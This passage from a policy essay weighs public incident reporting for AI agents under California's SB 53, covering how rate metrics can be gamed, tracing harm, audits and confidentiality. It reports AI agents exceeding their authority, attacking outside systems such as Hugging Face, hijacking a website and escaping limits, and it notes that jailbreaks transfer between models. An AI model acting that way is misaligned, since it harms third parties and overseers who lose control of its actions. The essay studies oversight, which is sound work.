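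Real events may not be independent. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and counting each agent separately would make one failure look like hundreds. If one badly designed test caused 30 of the rival's 45 events, the rival's high rate would be weak evidence about its usual practice. Readers would need figures from several quarters and a short description of any large cluster.

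The entry would also address a weakness in SB 53's incident reports. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of events, because regulators in other fields have sometimes asked for so many reports that they missed important ones. They would widen the criteria as officials learned from the reports. SB 53 did start narrowly, but mostly by requiring serious harm, and the attack on Hugging Face fell outside its criteria. A rule can instead limit the kinds of events that must be reported and still include mild cases.

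### A better figure without better safety

Heron's developer could change its published rate in several ways without changing how its agents behave.

| Change | Events counted | Agent-hours (millions) | Events per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Leave out failed attempts | 16 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Count only events that cost the victim over $10,000 | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Merge events with a common cause | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
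| Include hours from agents that cannot reach outside systems | 40 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Use faster chips that halve the time each task takes | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |

Changing the definition of an event can make a developer look much safer than a rival that counts everything. A threshold of $10,000 would also give a developer an incentive to value the damage from an event at $9,000. Events below the threshold, like factories that handled just under 25,000 pounds of a chemical, would not appear in the figures.

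The number of events per hour can mislead even if nobody tries to cheat. If faster chips let agents do the same work in half the time, the rate doubles even though each task is as safe as before. Counting events per task would avoid this, but a developer could then lower its rate by splitting one long task into ten short ones. Counting events per action has the same problem, since actions can be split too. The state would do better to publish the raw numbers of events, hours and tasks, so that researchers can calculate more than one rate. When it changes a definition, it should have developers report under both the old and new versions for a year. This would avoid the breaks in the data that make the Toxics Release Inventory so hard to interpret.

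Developers could also lower the rate by dropping their most dangerous tests. A company that stops testing how well its agents can hack will probably record fewer break-ins, but it will know less about its models. Surgeons similarly improved their figures by avoiding the sickest patients. Separate figures for testing and ordinary use would help, but the state might also have to require a minimum set of tests, which would mean setting a standard to make the disclosure meaningful.

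### Tracing the harm and fixing it

An entry like this assumes that somebody can trace each event to a developer. When the victim keeps good logs and the developer cooperates, this is easier than tracing a polluted stream to one driller. But it took months for the public to learn of OpenAI's connection to the hijacked German website.

Several parties can contribute to the same harm. A developer trains a model, another company builds a product on it, and a customer tells the product what to do. If the developer has released the model's weights, anyone can modify and run a copy, and the developer may never know. Bommasani and colleagues suggest collecting data on the use of such models from the companies that host them. They also note that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards, often works on other companies' models. Ranking developers gives readers little help with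 weaknesses that the developers share.

The cost of a fix varies even more. Isolating a test environment from the internet and watching agents more closely are the closest equivalents to a baker switching to a new oil. A large developer can probably afford either, and OpenAI promised to do both after the attack.

Other fixes would cost far more. Suppose a new model would bring in $100 million a month, and the developer delays it for two months to investigate unauthorised actions. The delay would postpone $200 million of revenue, about 450 times what the FDA estimated it would cost to reformulate one food product, and rivals may win some of the customers permanently. Restricting what an agent can do may also remove abilities people pay for, just as cutting the sugar in cookies can spoil their taste. Some failures may not have a reliable fix yet. Publishing the test results that led OpenAI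 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would not have told its engineers how to keep the model within its limits.

Disclosure seems most likely to improve ordinary precautions that developers already know how to take. It is less likely to make a company give up a profitable model, and it cannot produce a technique that nobody has invented.

### Who could put pressure on developers

Many of the people at risk from AI are not its customers. The neighbours of a chemical plant weren't its customers either, and most had little power over it. For disclosure to change what AI developers do, somebody else would have to react to the published figures.

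Business buyers look the most likely to act on disclosures. A bank that lets AI agents work on its own systems has reason to care how often they exceed their authority, and it can ask for a maximum rate in its contract. One such customer could matter more than thousands of individual subscribers. Governments also buy AI, and Bommasani and colleagues list this among the reasons governments need better information. But buyers care mainly about their own safety, so a bank may accept an agent that behaves well on its systems and badly on everyone else's. It can also switch only if a rival's agents are as capable and have a better record.

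Investors have a weaker reason to care about the worst cases, because they can lose no more than they put in. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its shareholders bear at most a tenth of the loss. They may even welcome evidence that a model has dangerous abilities, since a model that is good at hacking is probably good at other kinds of programming. Smaller incidents that lead to lawsuits or delays are more likely to worry them, just as withdrawal orders worried investors in mining companies.

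Insurers could charge a developer more if its agents often attacked outside systems, just as they charge employers with bad injury records more for workers' compensation. This might work well for common, modest losses, but insurers have no claims history from which to price a catastrophe and may exclude it from the policy.

AI companies' employees understand the risks better than most outsiders and are expensive to replace. In 2024, current and former staff at leading AI companies, along with researchers, signed an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about AI. Employers who feared costly reactions from their workers also seem to have responded to the federal press releases on workplace safety. But AI staff need to be able to speak without losing their jobs. According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments to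 SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

Whistleblower laws often cover only reports of illegal conduct, and breaking a company's own safety policy is usually legal. SB 53 closes this gap, which Bommasani and colleagues had identified, for the staff it protects. It requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a violation of the law.

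Regulators have the most leverage, since they can impose penalties that customers and investors cannot. Bui suspected that the Toxics Release Inventory worked mainly through state governments that used its data, and AI disclosures may work the same way. That would require officials who can interpret the disclosures, and Shen and colleagues say government agencies have few, if any, AI experts.

### Who can check the figures

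Outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, but they may need the developer's permission. Many companies' terms of service prohibit research into their models' flaws, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work. Even with that protection, someone would have to inspect the developer's logs to verify the number of agent-hours or see what happened in an internal test.

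California is starting to regulate independent AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, from January 2029, only registered auditors may assess AI systems for compliance with state law. Governor Newsom has since brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, but an audit may reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm. Newsom's September order also raised the possibility of stationing verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

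An auditor with full access to the logs can confirm that a developer counted every event it noticed, but some events will have escaped the developer's notice too. Reports from victims can help estimate how many. Suppose the developer's list has 40 events, victims and security firms list 25 that they traced to its agents, and 10 events appear on both lists. The developer has found 10 of the 25 events on the outside list, or 40 per cent. If it finds the same share of all events, the true total is

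40 × 25 / 10 = 100

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the developer's and victims' lists are independent. But both are more likely to notice a large attack than a small one, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Even this low estimate would show that a developer reporting 40 events had probably missed many more.

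### The threat of stricter rules

The sixth condition clearly holds in California. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers. Developers therefore have a reason to show that they can behave responsibly without new rules. Congress could weaken that incentive by overriding the state laws.

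A company that fears regulation can also lobby against it, and the industry had already persuaded legislators to weaken SB 53. The threat of stricter rules improves safety only if developers expect better conduct to influence legislators. If they think stricter rules are coming anyway, they may save their money for complying with those. If safety improves while stricter rules are pending, researchers will again struggle to tell which cause was responsible.

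### Secrets, and telling only officials

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some facts private. An exact account of how an agent escaped could help somebody repeat the attack. A would-be terrorist could use a high score on a virology test to choose a model. The number of agent-hours might show rivals how heavily a company relies on its agents.

Bommasani and colleagues would address these concerns differently depending on the kind of information. They think developers can safely describe risks in general terms, but should warn anyone who can fix a specific vulnerability before publishing it. They see little commercial harm in publishing facts that rivals already know, and suggest giving sensitive facts to the government, provided it can keep them secure.

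A count of past incidents is less dangerous to publish than instructions or a score for weapons knowledge. Requiring companies to publish one is also easier to defend in court, because American judges are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if it covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and is not too burdensome. A count is closer to that kind of information than a company's opinion of its catastrophic risks, though a developer could still dispute whether a particular action was unauthorised.

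If companies reported only to officials and not to the public, secrets would be better protected and the reports might be more candid. Companies often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it, so regulators in some fields offer confidentiality or limited immunity. An engineer will probably describe a mistake more frankly to an investigator than in a document that journalists will read.

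Confidential reporting removes most of the pressure that made the older laws work. Business buyers cannot write a limit into a contract if they have never seen the figure, and journalists cannot name the worst developer. The mine safety rule seems to have worked by putting already public records in front of investors, so who receives the information can matter even when none of it is new.

It also leaves everything to officials, who may lack the staff or the will to act. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the federal cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident reporting system could cost billions of dollars to run over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be larger. UA.News reports that California's proposals would give regulators the verifiers' unredacted findings. These would be useful only if state officials had time to read them.

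California could instead split the information into public and confidential reports. Developers would publish their event counts and agent-hours under their own names every quarter, and give officials a confidential account of how each event happened. If the exact hours were commercially sensitive, the state could publish them in bands, though this would make the rate less precise. Developers would still have a reason to under-report events, because the counts would appear under their names, so officials would also need to collect reports from victims and compare them with the developers' reports.
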